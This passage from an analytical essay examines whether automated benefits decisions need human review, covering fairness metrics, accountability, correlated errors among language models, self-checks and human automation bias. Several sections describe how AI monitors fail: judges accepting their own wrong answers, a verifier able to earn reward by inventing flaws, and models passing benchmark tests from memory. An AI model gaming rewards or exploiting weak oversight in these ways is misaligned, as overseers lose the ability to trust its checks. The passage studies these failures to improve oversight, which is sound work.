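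Context matters outside discrimination law too. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) describes a student who keeps getting poor marks. Her teacher talks to her, learns that she is looking after her siblings, and extends her deadlines. Software could have asked the same questions, but the teacher also decided that caring for siblings justified an exception. If no rule covers such a case, somebody needs the discretion to decide it.

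### A choice that the numbers leave open

Some value judgements remain even if the agency has all the facts. Suppose the benefits system has provisionally granted 1,000 claims in each of two groups, A and B, and a self-check flags grants as wrong. In both groups, the check flags 80 percent of the ineligible claimants, and 80 percent of its flags are correct.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
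| Ineligible claimants | 300 | 100 |
| Ineligible claimants flagged | 240 | 80 |
| All claimants flagged | 300 | 100 |
| Eligible claimants flagged | 60 of 700 | 20 of 900 |
| False alarm rate | 8.6% | 2.2% |

The check is equally precise in both groups, but an eligible person in group A is almost four times as likely to have her claim held up. This follows from a general formula:

f = s × (1 − v)/v × p/(1 − p)

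Here f is the false alarm rate, s is the share of ineligible claimants that the check finds, v is the share of its flags that are right, and p is the share of the group's claimants who are ineligible. If s and v are the same in both groups but p differs, f must also differ, unless the check finds no ineligible claimants or never raises a false alarm.

The agency could equalize the false alarm rates, but it would have to give up something else. If it kept the precision at 80 percent in both groups and lowered group A's false alarm rate to 2.2 percent, the check could find only about 62 of the 300 ineligible claimants in group A, compared with 80 of the 100 in group B. If it instead flagged more people in group B until the false alarm rates matched, it would hold up 77 eligible people there instead of 20, and at most 56 percent of its flags in that group would be right.

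A monitor that compares precision will find nothing wrong with the original check. One that compares false alarm rates and tolerates a gap of 5 percentage points will flag it, because the gap is 6.3 points. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) finds that the value judgements behind such measures often remain implicit, as does the reasoning of the Court of Justice.

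Human reviewers face the same problem, because the formula applies to caseworkers as well as software. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, notes that the common measures of false positives cannot all be equal across groups at once, and that human decisions can distribute errors just as unfairly while making more of them. This conflict between measures is a reason for someone with authority to decide how to share the errors between the groups, but not for a caseworker to read each file.

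### A hearing before someone who can change the decision

Huq retells a story from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*. Catherine Taylor of Arkansas could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. No one found the mistake until one conscientious person looked into the result. Like the claimant with the stranger's income record, Taylor knew something that was not in the file.

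Correcting facts is one purpose of a hearing. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, add that people find a legal system legitimate partly because they can tell their side of the story, which requires knowing the agency's side. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Ezra Waldman, who found that people considered legal decisions less legitimate the more AI was involved. But people's judgments depended far more on whether someone had collected the data for that particular decision or a third party had pooled it.

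A human signature can make a decision look more legitimate without giving the claimant a real hearing. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to draft rulings on unemployment benefits with AI. The tool would read the hearing transcript and the evidence, and recommend approving, denying or modifying the claim. A human referee would review the recommendation and either sign it or revise it, and the state agency would investigate the discrepancy only if she revised it. The aim was to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes, which is hardly enough for a referee to weigh the evidence herself.

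Software could handle part of an effective appeal. If the claimant uploads her payslip, it can compare the payslip with the income record, correct the mistake and restart the payment within minutes. That may serve her better than a caseworker with a backlog. But if she accepts all the facts and objects that the rule is unlawful, or that her case deserves an exception, she needs someone with the authority to set the rule aside. The agency could let software grant exceptions, but she could then reasonably ask who decided which exceptions it may grant, and how to object to those limits.

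### Someone who answers for the decision

Corrêa and colleagues give two main reasons for holding people legally liable: it compensates victims and deters misconduct. Holding software liable would not directly achieve either aim, because software has no legal personality, no money and no fear of penalties.

This does not show that a caseworker must approve each refusal. The agency can pay the compensation, and the minister can answer to parliament. Adding a caseworker may even make it harder to hold the right people responsible. Crootof and colleagues think it can be fair to hold her responsible if she has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Without these, she may become what M. C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", someone blamed for things she could not control. Elish uses the related term "moral crumple zone" for someone whose blame protects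 the technology and the people who designed, bought or deployed it.

Crootof and colleagues describe such a case at sea. In 2017 the American destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with another ship, and ten sailors died. The destroyer's new navigation system was prone to errors, so the captain ran it in manual mode. He did not know that this switched off several safeguards and let sailors transfer the steering between stations without realising it. The display showed which station was steering, but the text was so small that neither helmsman noticed. The Navy charged the captain with homicide. Nobody who had developed or deployed the system faced any known consequences, and the Navy later spent nearly half a billion dollars on a modified version. Chiodo and colleagues likewise warn against making scapegoats of people for failures that are often beyond their control.

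### Dignity

Crootof and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weaker version of the argument from dignity. In the strong version, a machine that makes an important decision about a person treats her as an object by reducing her to her data, so a human decision is more respectful simply because a human makes it. In the weaker version, a person in the process protects dignity by doing something useful, such as listening to the claimant or adapting the decision to her situation.

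Huq doubts that human decisions are kinder. A welfare claimant may have to explain her failings to a powerful stranger, who ranks her in a few minutes and may dislike her. An impersonal system could spare her this. Some users of Woebot, an automated therapist, similarly find it easier to talk to because they do not feel judged. This is a good argument for letting claimants choose a machine, but a weaker one for imposing a machine on those who ask for a person.

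Cary Coglianese, in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may in time give way to calls for decisions by AI. If the offence lies in how people feel about machines, it could then fade. Defenders of the strong argument can answer that respect does not depend on current attitudes, but they would then have to explain why a careful automated decision is more disrespectful than one a referee signs off in five minutes.

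### Nine roles for a person

Regulators may want a person in an automated process for other reasons. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that the person might fill. They do not argue for or against handing decisions to software, but one can ask whether software could fill each role.

| Role | What the person does | Could software do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Corrects errors and bias, and adapts results to individual circumstances | Partly: it can correct errors if it has reference information, but someone must define bias and decide which exceptions are allowable |
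| Resilience | Takes over or stops the system when it fails | Often, for failures that designers foresaw |
| Justificatory | Gives reasons for the decision | It can write reasons, though claimants may not accept them |
| Dignitary | Shows respect for the person affected | Not on the strong argument from dignity; largely on the weaker one |
| Accountability | Bears liability or blame | No, as long as it has no legal personality |
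| Stand-in | Serves as proof that someone has dealt with the risks | Yes, since a certificate could be just as symbolic |
| Friction | Slows the system down | Yes, for example with a compulsory waiting period |
| "Warm body" | Keeps a human job | No, by definition |
| Interface | Connects the system with its users | Often |

Software cannot bear blame or preserve a human job, however accurate it becomes. A refused claimant has an interest in someone answering for the refusal, but the job may matter only to the person who holds it. An overseer kept only as a symbol could even harm claimants if the agency relied on her presence and dropped better safeguards.

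An agency that wants a human decision for one of these reasons should therefore state which one. If it wants to slow refusals down, a ten-day delay before each one takes effect may work better than a caseworker who signs hundreds of letters a day.

### A better machine instead of a person

Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues that one should judge a decision process by its results across all cases. Even criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt rather than certainty, so they accept that some innocent people will be convicted. A mistake in one person's case does not by itself show that the system has wronged her. If machines make fewer errors than officials at the same task, a human reviewer may add more mistakes than she removes. Huq gives the example of American sentencing, where differences between judges' sentences rose sharply after the Supreme Court made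 the federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005.

Huq argues that allowing only refused claimants to appeal would not solve the problem. Wealth, education and social class may affect who appeals, and some of those who do will be ineligible. The reviewer cannot easily tell honest claimants from dishonest ones, and a benefit that goes to the wrong person may not reach someone in need. Where the law lists exactly which facts matter, new facts may be irrelevant. Huq would rather spend the time testing and repairing the whole system. He tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human decision. This would require at least sound training data and common performance standards.

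His argument is strongest against reviewers who second-guess a prediction, and weaker against appeals that bring in new evidence. A reviewer can't look up whether a prisoner will reoffend, but can use a payslip to check whether the income in a claimant's file is theirs. Criminal courts accept that some errors will occur, yet they still let convicted people appeal. An audit may prevent future mistakes but still leave a current claimant without money for rent. Someone would also have to define "well-calibrated" before the proposed right could be applied. The check for groups A and B is equally precise in both, which is close to what statisticians mean by calibration, but it delays far more eligible people in group A.

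Huq also points out that people are inconsistent and hard to understand. He cites a study of asylum decisions in which the relevant facts explained only about a third of the outcomes. Nobody can observe a judge's reasoning, and people often cannot explain how they reached a conclusion. With software, an auditor can change one fact in a file, rerun the case and see whether the result changes. Developers can then correct a bias in one place, whereas an agency would have to change the habits of hundreds of caseworkers.

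A consistent system, however, can repeat the same mistake in every similar case, while a claimant whom one caseworker misjudges may do better with the next. Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that human flaws do not justify handing decisions to machines, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. To review an official's decision, a court needs a justification that it can test against the law and the file and that the agency has to stand by, not an account of what happened in the official's brain. AI systems can now draft such justifications too, so the opacity of human or machine reasoning is not a good argument for either side.

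Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto, in Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), criticise what they see as a naive assumption of human exceptionalism in EU technology law. They argue that people seem trustworthy because their failings are familiar, while machines seem unpredictable. Legislators may therefore preserve bad practices because people carry them out, and overlook well-designed automation that would do better. Schwemer and Koivisto want lawmakers to explain where in a process a person is necessary, why, and by what standard to judge that person's contribution, but they do not call for removing people. Their criticism is a serious objection to any argument that assumes people make better decisions. The argument from accountability, however, would hold even if the responsible official were a worse judge than the software.

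Huq himself considers machines unsuitable where there is too little data, where there is no good measure of the thing to predict, or where a decision has an ethical component. Many questions that courts decide have such a component, so he leaves many decisions to people. But he bases these limits on what machine learning could do in 2020, before agencies could use AI to draft whole rulings with reasons, so the limits may hold less well now.

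### What better technology would change

Suppose the benefits agency had a system that could access every relevant record, erred less often than any caseworker, and could question claimants and explain its decisions in plain language. Such a system would weaken the argument from unlisted circumstances, because it could find out about a cleaner's unusual month or a student's siblings. There would also be fewer errors to divide between groups A and B. But unless the system were perfect, somebody would still have to decide how to divide the remaining errors, and whether a disadvantage like Parris's should count.

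Such a system could also handle most appeals about facts. A person would still be needed when a claimant challenged the rule itself, as long as only people had the authority to change it. Accountability depends even less on technology. A compensation fund could pay victims without finding anyone at fault, but it would not deter a careless minister or give voters someone to remove from office. Corrêa and colleagues call human involvement a normative and political choice, which societies may keep making even if they can automate oversight.

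The strong argument from dignity does not depend on how well the system performs, so no improvement in performance would weaken it, but it rests on a premise that many people reject. It is also the only one of these arguments that would clearly require a person to decide every important case. The parts of the other arguments that would still apply to a better system require people to choose the standards, hear challenges to the rules and answer for the system. The agency could meet those requirements without having a caseworker read each refusal.

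## Experiments on automated self-checks

If an agency's caseworkers no longer read each refusal, the agency would rely on self-checks to find the wrong ones. It could run several checks on every decision, hoping each would catch what the others missed. This works well only if the checks fail on different cases. Engineers tested that assumption on ordinary software decades before people used language models to review each other.

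### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In the 1980s, some engineers wanted to make software more reliable by having several people write the same program separately and letting the programs vote on each output. They assumed that the programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

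Knight and Leveson gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for an anti-missile program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random test cases and compared the results with those of an extensively tested reference program.

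The programs were very good. Six never failed, and even the worst was right in 99 percent of the tests. From the failure rate of each program, one can calculate how often at least two should fail on the same test if they fail independently:

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P₀ − P₁

If the programs failed independently, their measured failure rates would predict about 126 tests in a million in which two or more failed. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255, about ten times as many, and in two of those tests eight programs failed together.

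Some of the shared mistakes are easy to understand. The program had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, which can be done by calculating the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot about 180 degrees. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people go wrong in the same places even without communicating. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how programmers work would do little to prevent shared mistakes.

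The experiment used one short program, and Knight and Leveson say the result may not extend to others. They reject the assumption that errors are independent, which makes voting look so reliable, but they do not reject voting itself. People made the correlated errors, so a second caseworker may well repeat the first one's mistakes too.

### Errors that language models share

Language models have more in common than those students did, because developers train them on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. One dataset contains 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. In another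 dataset, which covered more models and mostly had more options per question, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent.

Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but accurate models tended to share errors even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from faulty answer keys, since two models that correctly answer a mislabelled question will appear to share a mistake. An agency that buys its system from one company and its checker from another should still not assume that the system and checker will fail independently.

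Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right on 81 percent of questions by chance alone, so simple agreement makes good models look more alike than they are. Goel and colleagues correct for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

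The expected agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more than that, and a higher value means their errors overlap more. Goel and colleagues found that κ rises with capability among widely used models. More capable models make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes are more alike.

Forecasting studies allow a rough comparison of how similar errors are among AI models and among people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to predict the outcomes of 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The paper cites earlier work that typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Those people answered other questions, which may explain part of the gap.

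When models make the same errors, a majority vote among them can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on legal questions and found that a majority vote among 15 models answered 84.3 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. If 15 models were each right 75 percent of the time and failed independently, the majority would be right about 98 percent of the time. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4 percent of the questions, but it was often outvoted.

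### What shared errors would cost the benefits agency

Suppose 2,000 of the agency's 100,000 decisions are wrongful refusals and the rest are correct. A self-check misses 10 percent of the wrongful refusals, so 200 remain. A second check that also misses 10 percent, independently of the first, would leave 20.

Now suppose half of the wrongful refusals share a cause with the checker's mistakes. For instance, the system and the checker may both rely on the same income record or apply the residence exception incorrectly in the same way. The checker misses 800 of these 1,000 refusals (80 percent) and 100 of the other 1,000 (10 percent). If a second check misses the same 800, it can only reduce the other 100 to 10.

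| Wrongful refusals that remain | No check | One check | Two checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors independent of the checks | 2,000 | 200 | 20 |
| Half the errors share a cause with the checks | 2,000 | 900 | 810 |

More checks of this type would never bring the number of missed refusals below 800. A check that uses different information could miss far fewer. If the second check compared claims with the employers' payrolls and missed only 10 percent of the refusals that reached it, 90 would remain instead of 810. This example illustrates Li and colleagues' argument that a monitor cannot detect what is missing from its record.

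False alarms also create work for reviewers. If a check flags 5 percent of the 98,000 correct decisions, it produces 4,900 false alarms. In the case with shared causes, it also flags 1,100 wrongful refusals, so fewer than one in five flags are correct. A second check that raised false alarms independently at the same rate would add 4,655 false alarms and find only 90 more wrongful refusals. Reviewers would have to examine about 52 new false alarms for each additional claimant helped.

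These rates are invented, and an agency would have to measure its own. Most importantly, it would need to find the share of errors with a common cause, which it cannot learn by testing each check alone.

### Models as judges of their own work

A checker may also be more lenient towards some systems than others. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without access to the correct answers. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but 67 percent of a larger Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model was right 41 percent of the time and the Llama model 51 percent. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy.

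A judge can favor another model simply because it would give the same wrong answers itself, and so is unlikely to mark them as wrong. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves for this reason, especially models from the same company. The judges also underrated more accurate models.

In several experiments, models were bad at checking their own work, even though using the same model again is the most natural choice for a developer. *RiddleBench* (2025) tested how well a reasoning model could assess flawed solutions to puzzles. The model detected the flaws in another model's reasoning 44.1 percent of the time, but in its own only 17.3 percent.

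Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, studied this more closely with six small models that answer questions about medical images. Each model answered a question and then judged its answer in a fresh session. On average, the models accepted 71 percent of their own wrong answers. Jin and colleagues also had each model judge wrong answers from all six, without telling it which model had produced them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, they found that the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the judge had produced it. A judge that accepts half of the other models' errors would therefore accept between 70 and 90 percent of its own.

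Hiding the first answer and having the model start again usually failed to solve this, because in 79 percent of cases the model repeated its error or gave an answer compatible with it. A narrower test worked better. The model compared two candidate answers, worked out which visible detail would distinguish them, and then looked for that detail without access to either answer. This overturned 24 percent of the wrong acceptances, but also 12 percent of the right ones. In the benefits agency, a reviewer could similarly ask whether the date of birth in the income record matches the claimant's, instead of asking whether the refusal is right. If the record includes a date of birth, this would reveal that the income belongs to a stranger.

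The size of the bias varies. *UDA* (2025) compared judges on one set of answers and found that some overrated their own answers by up to 90 percent relative to other judges, while others underrated them by up to 38 percent. Because a model's own answers may deserve higher marks, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) recommends comparing a judge's marks with trusted marks for the same answers. More capable models may not solve the problem. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025), they were more accurate judges overall but still favored their own wrong answers.

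### Asking a model to reconsider

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to review and revise their answers without outside feedback. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5 percent to 91.5 percent after one round and 89 percent after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8 percent to 38.1 percent after one round. Huang and colleagues also showed that some earlier studies reporting gains had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. With this method, GPT-4's accuracy on the mathematics problems rose to 97.5 percent, because it no longer changed right answers into wrong ones.

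Those models are long out of date, and more recent results are mixed. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 29 models with publicly available weights. Revising their own answers lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 settings on a reading test, 10 of 28 on the school mathematics problems, and 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning. In the other settings it often helped, sometimes a lot. One small model corrected 381 wrong mathematics answers and spoiled 44 right ones, which raised its accuracy by 25.5 percentage points. But those 44 were 19 percent of the answers it had originally got right.

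The effect of revision depends on how good the model was to begin with. If a is the initial accuracy, r the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and h the share of right answers that it spoils, then accuracy changes by

Δ = (1 − a) × r − a × h

Suppose the benefits system makes 100,000 decisions and gets 98 percent of them right, and that revision corrects half of the wrong decisions but introduces errors into 2 percent of the right ones. Revision then corrects 1,000 errors and introduces 1,960, so the total rises from 2,000 to 2,960. It would reduce the total only if it introduced errors into less than about 1 percent of the right decisions. The agency could avoid this harm by having the system refer doubtful decisions to a caseworker instead of changing them. The 1,960 cases would then be false alarms, which take up staff time but do not in themselves deprive anyone of a benefit.

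Revision works best where a model can test its answer against explicit conditions. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five models logic puzzles that required assigning "true" or "false" to each variable so that a list of conditions held. Solutions to such puzzles can be very hard to find but are easy to check. Revision eliminated about two thirds of the errors on average and changed at most 2.1 percent of all answers from right to wrong. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's accuracy rose from 97 to 100 percent. But on multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75 percent of all answers and changed 13.25 percent from right to wrong.

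A benefits decision contains both types of task. Once the claimant's income is known, it is easy to check whether it exceeds the limit. Deciding whether a cleaner's unusually good month counts as her normal pay is more like the reasoning questions.

### Training a model to verify

The models in most of these experiments had not learned to check answers as a separate skill. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on mathematics problems. In one version they rewarded a model for solving a problem, and in the other for correctly judging whether its own solution was right. The judging version used equal numbers of right and wrong solutions so that a model could not succeed by always answering "right".

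Chen and colleagues then had the models judge solutions that a different model had written. The smallest model was right 45.6 percent of the time before training, 46.0 percent after training to solve problems, and 62.3 percent after training to verify. For the largest, the figures were 64.5, 68.8 and 69.5 percent. Training to verify helped the smallest model much more than training to solve problems did, but it helped the largest hardly any more. Even 69.5 percent accuracy would be far too low for a check on refusals.

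Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, got much better results with a large model that writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language. Before the special training, the model often claimed that its proofs were correct even when another model could easily find flaws. The researchers changed this in several steps:

1. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs as correct, nearly correct or fundamentally flawed, and the researchers trained a verifier to predict these scores.
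2. The verifier could earn a full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaw. The researchers therefore trained another model to check whether the reported flaws were real.
3. They trained the model that writes the proofs to assess its own work too, and rewarded it for admitting errors as well as for correct proofs.
4. In the last two rounds of training, automated checks replaced the human scoring entirely. Quality checks showed that their labels agreed well with the judgement of experts.

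For the hardest problems, the model wrote many proofs, checked each one 64 times and improved the most promising. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human participant scored 90. Mathematicians graded the final proofs and found that the ones that passed all 64 checks were correct, and that the model usually identified the real problems in the ones that fell short.

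This is strong evidence that a model can learn to check its own work and take over much of the checking that experts did at first. But a proof is an unusually favourable case because it contains everything a reader needs to judge it, unlike the benefits file that includes a stranger's income.

### Proof checkers and calibrated thresholds

Ordinary software can check a proof more strictly if the proof is written in a formal language. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a step only if it follows from earlier steps by fixed rules, however persuasive the argument is. If the checker has no faults, it will not accept an invalid proof. The main remaining risk is that the formal statement differs from what its author meant to prove. The benefits agency could use such a tool to prove that its program always applies the income formula correctly. Nobody would then have to recalculate individual claims,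 though someone would still have to confirm that the formula matches the law.

Few decisions about people allow a proof, but an agency can often limit how many errors it makes. To do this, it calibrates a threshold on past cases for which it knows the right answer. Suppose the agency proposes to let the system decide every claim with a confidence score above 0.95. It draws a random sample of n such claims and investigates each one. If the true error rate is e, the probability of finding no errors in the sample is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives

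e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the agency finds no errors in 3,000 claims, it can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about one in 1,000. If it finds errors, this upper limit will be higher, and the agency may have to raise the threshold and pass more claims to staff. It should then test the new threshold on a fresh sample, because if it tries many thresholds on the same claims, it will eventually get a good result by luck.

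This is one of the best uses of a self-check, since the agency sets the error rate and can show how it did so. Very low error rates take far more cases to demonstrate. By the same formula, a limit of one in a million would require about three million investigated claims without an error. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concluded that testing cannot establish the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs, or show that separately written programs fail independently at those rates.

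The calibration also holds only while new claims resemble the sample. If the agency calibrates its threshold in a year of steady employment and many people then start working for several employers at once, the error rate may rise without any change in the system. The limit also applies to the average error rate across all automatic decisions, not to the rate for each group. If the limit is 1 percent, people with no fixed address make up 2 percent of the decisions, and the system is wrong about a fifth of them, these errors add only 0.4 percentage points to the average, so the agency could still meet its target while failing this group badly. It can calibrate a separate threshold for each group, but it would need a large enough sample from each.

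### When the test itself is wrong

A self-check can apply its specification perfectly and still give wrong results if the specification is faulty. Even software developers, who have more experience with automated tests than almost anyone else, find it difficult to get the specification right.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that companies widely used to measure the abilities of AI models. Each problem describes a fault in a real program, which the model has to repair, and automated tests check whether the repair works. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having experts review 1,699 problems from an older collection, with three experts per problem, and remove the unsuitable ones.

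In February 2026, OpenAI reported in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. It chose problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 percent of the 138. In 35.5 percent, the tests demanded details that a correct repair did not need. For example, one test tried to load a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentioned, so it rejected any repair that used another name. In 18.8 percent, the tests checked for extra features missing from the description. Another 5.1 percent had other flaws.

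OpenAI chose to audit problems that its model often failed, so the 59.4 percent fault rate cannot be generalized to the whole set. The flawed problems it found make up about 16 percent of the 500, and there may be more among those it did not audit. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, also labels the set as flawed on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

These faults caused the tests to reject correct work. OpenAI also found reason to distrust some of the passes, because the models it examined had been trained on at least some of the problems and solutions and could reproduce details from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. For one of them, the tests required a specific setting that the description did not mention, and the model recalled it from the program's release notes.

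A benefits agency could make similar mistakes. A verifier that accepts only payslips with a tax number would reject valid ones from employers who use a different format. A developer who repeatedly adjusts the system until it passes the agency's test cases may also improve its results on those cases but not on others. People wrote the faulty tests, and the three experts who reviewed each problem in 2024 did not catch the faults, so human review does not guarantee a correct specification either. Still, it took people to find the faults, which they did by examining individual cases where the test and the system disagreed. An agency could do the same with a sample of its flags.

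### Hiring, dialects and small groups

Experiments are easier in mathematics and programming, where the correct answers are usually known, than in matters of rights, where people often disagree about them. Kim and colleagues faced this problem when they had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés matched 30 job descriptions. They rated 450 of the pairs themselves and used their ratings as the standard, though they acknowledged that such ratings are subjective. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65, so a second model would often have supported the first one's misjudgement of an applicant.

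Kim and colleagues also simulated how this could affect job seekers. Each employer ranked the applicants for the same job description and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers ranked people at random, almost everyone would get at least one interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent of the applicants got none. Some of them may have been unsuitable, and careful human recruiters might have rejected them everywhere too. But if one model wrongly rejected an applicant, the next employer's model might also wrongly reject them.

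The experiment measured how similar the models' errors were, not how often a bias detector would miss discrimination or raise a false alarm. An agency would need to know both rates for each group, not only the average. Suppose the benefits agency uses a filter to block abusive messages from claimants, and the filter wrongly blocks 5 percent of harmless messages. If a tenth of the harmless messages are in a regional dialect and the rest are in the standard language, the filter could be blocking 23 percent of the dialect messages and 3 percent of the others. Dialect speakers would then have much more trouble reaching the agency, but the average would not show this.

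A monitor that compares groups can reveal such differences, but chance also produces gaps, particularly in small groups. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm when group A's refusal rate exceeds group B's by more than 2 percentage points, and it compares 200 claims from each group. If the system's true refusal rate is 10 percent for both groups, chance alone will trigger the alarm nearly a quarter of the time. If the true rates are 14 percent for group A and 10 percent for group B, the monitor will fail to raise the alarm more than a quarter of the time. With 1,000 claims from each group, both error rates fall below 10 percent, and with 10,000 both errors become extremely rare.

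A large agency can collect 10,000 claims from its main groups within months, but it might need years to collect that many from a small minority. If the monitor instead compared 200 new claims from each group every month, it would almost certainly raise at least one false alarm a year, and staff might learn to ignore it. The agency could raise the alarm threshold, but the monitor would then miss more of the real gaps in the groups with the least data.

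## Experiments on human overseers

A flag helps a wrongly refused claimant only if the caseworker who receives it reverses the refusal. Caseworkers can therefore be tested in the same way as a model that revises its own answers, by measuring the share of wrong outputs they correct and the share of right ones they make wrong. Few experiments on human oversight report both numbers, but some give enough data to estimate them.

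### People, AI and the two together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together did a task. To compare results across different tasks, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of the individual scores.

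People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 on this scale. But they did worse, by 0.23, than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. On average, then, using only the better of the two would have produced better results.

The result depended on the type of task. When people chose from a fixed set of options, they and the AI together scored 0.27 below the better of the two alone. When people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination scored 0.19 higher than the better one alone. That gain is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between the two types of task is statistically significant. Deciding whether to grant a benefit is a choice between fixed options, while drafting the letter is a creative task.

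It mattered even more who was better to begin with. Combinations gained 0.46 over the better party when people outperformed the AI, and lost 0.54 when the AI outperformed people. One team of researchers ran the same experiment with different tasks, and two of them show the contrast:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
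| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement over the AI's. If they are right, this is a problem for oversight, because agencies tend to automate tasks that the machine does better. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in a 1983 paper that the EDPS quotes. An organisation installs an automatic system because it outperforms the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is working properly.

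The meta-analysis doesn't fully support the inference *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) draws from it, that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. When the AI was better at the task than people were, its help improved their performance by 0.74 over working alone, which was more than the average gain. In the hotel task, it raised their accuracy from 55 to 69 percent. People working with the AI did worse only in comparison with the AI working by itself.

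The experiments predate today's models, and their results vary widely. In more than 95 percent of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the average mainly describes that arrangement. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average gain of 0.22 could also be due to chance, but dividing the work this way suits the benefits agency, where software could calculate entitlements and caseworkers could phone employers. A caseworker who only rereads the file is probably more like the people who judged hotel reviews.

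### Radiologists who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, measured how often people correct a particular wrong output, which an average over many tasks cannot show. In the experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each image a category on a standard scale of breast findings, after seeing a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

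| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column shows the share of wrong suggestions that the radiologists corrected. Even the most experienced corrected fewer than half, and they gave a wrong category in 17.7 percent of the cases where the suggestion was right. If these rates hold for the 40 mammograms with mixed advice, the inexperienced radiologists got about 62 percent of them right and the very experienced about 71 percent, compared with 70 percent for the suggestions alone. Supervision by the inexperienced group thus made the results worse, and supervision by the very experienced group improved them by about one percentage point.

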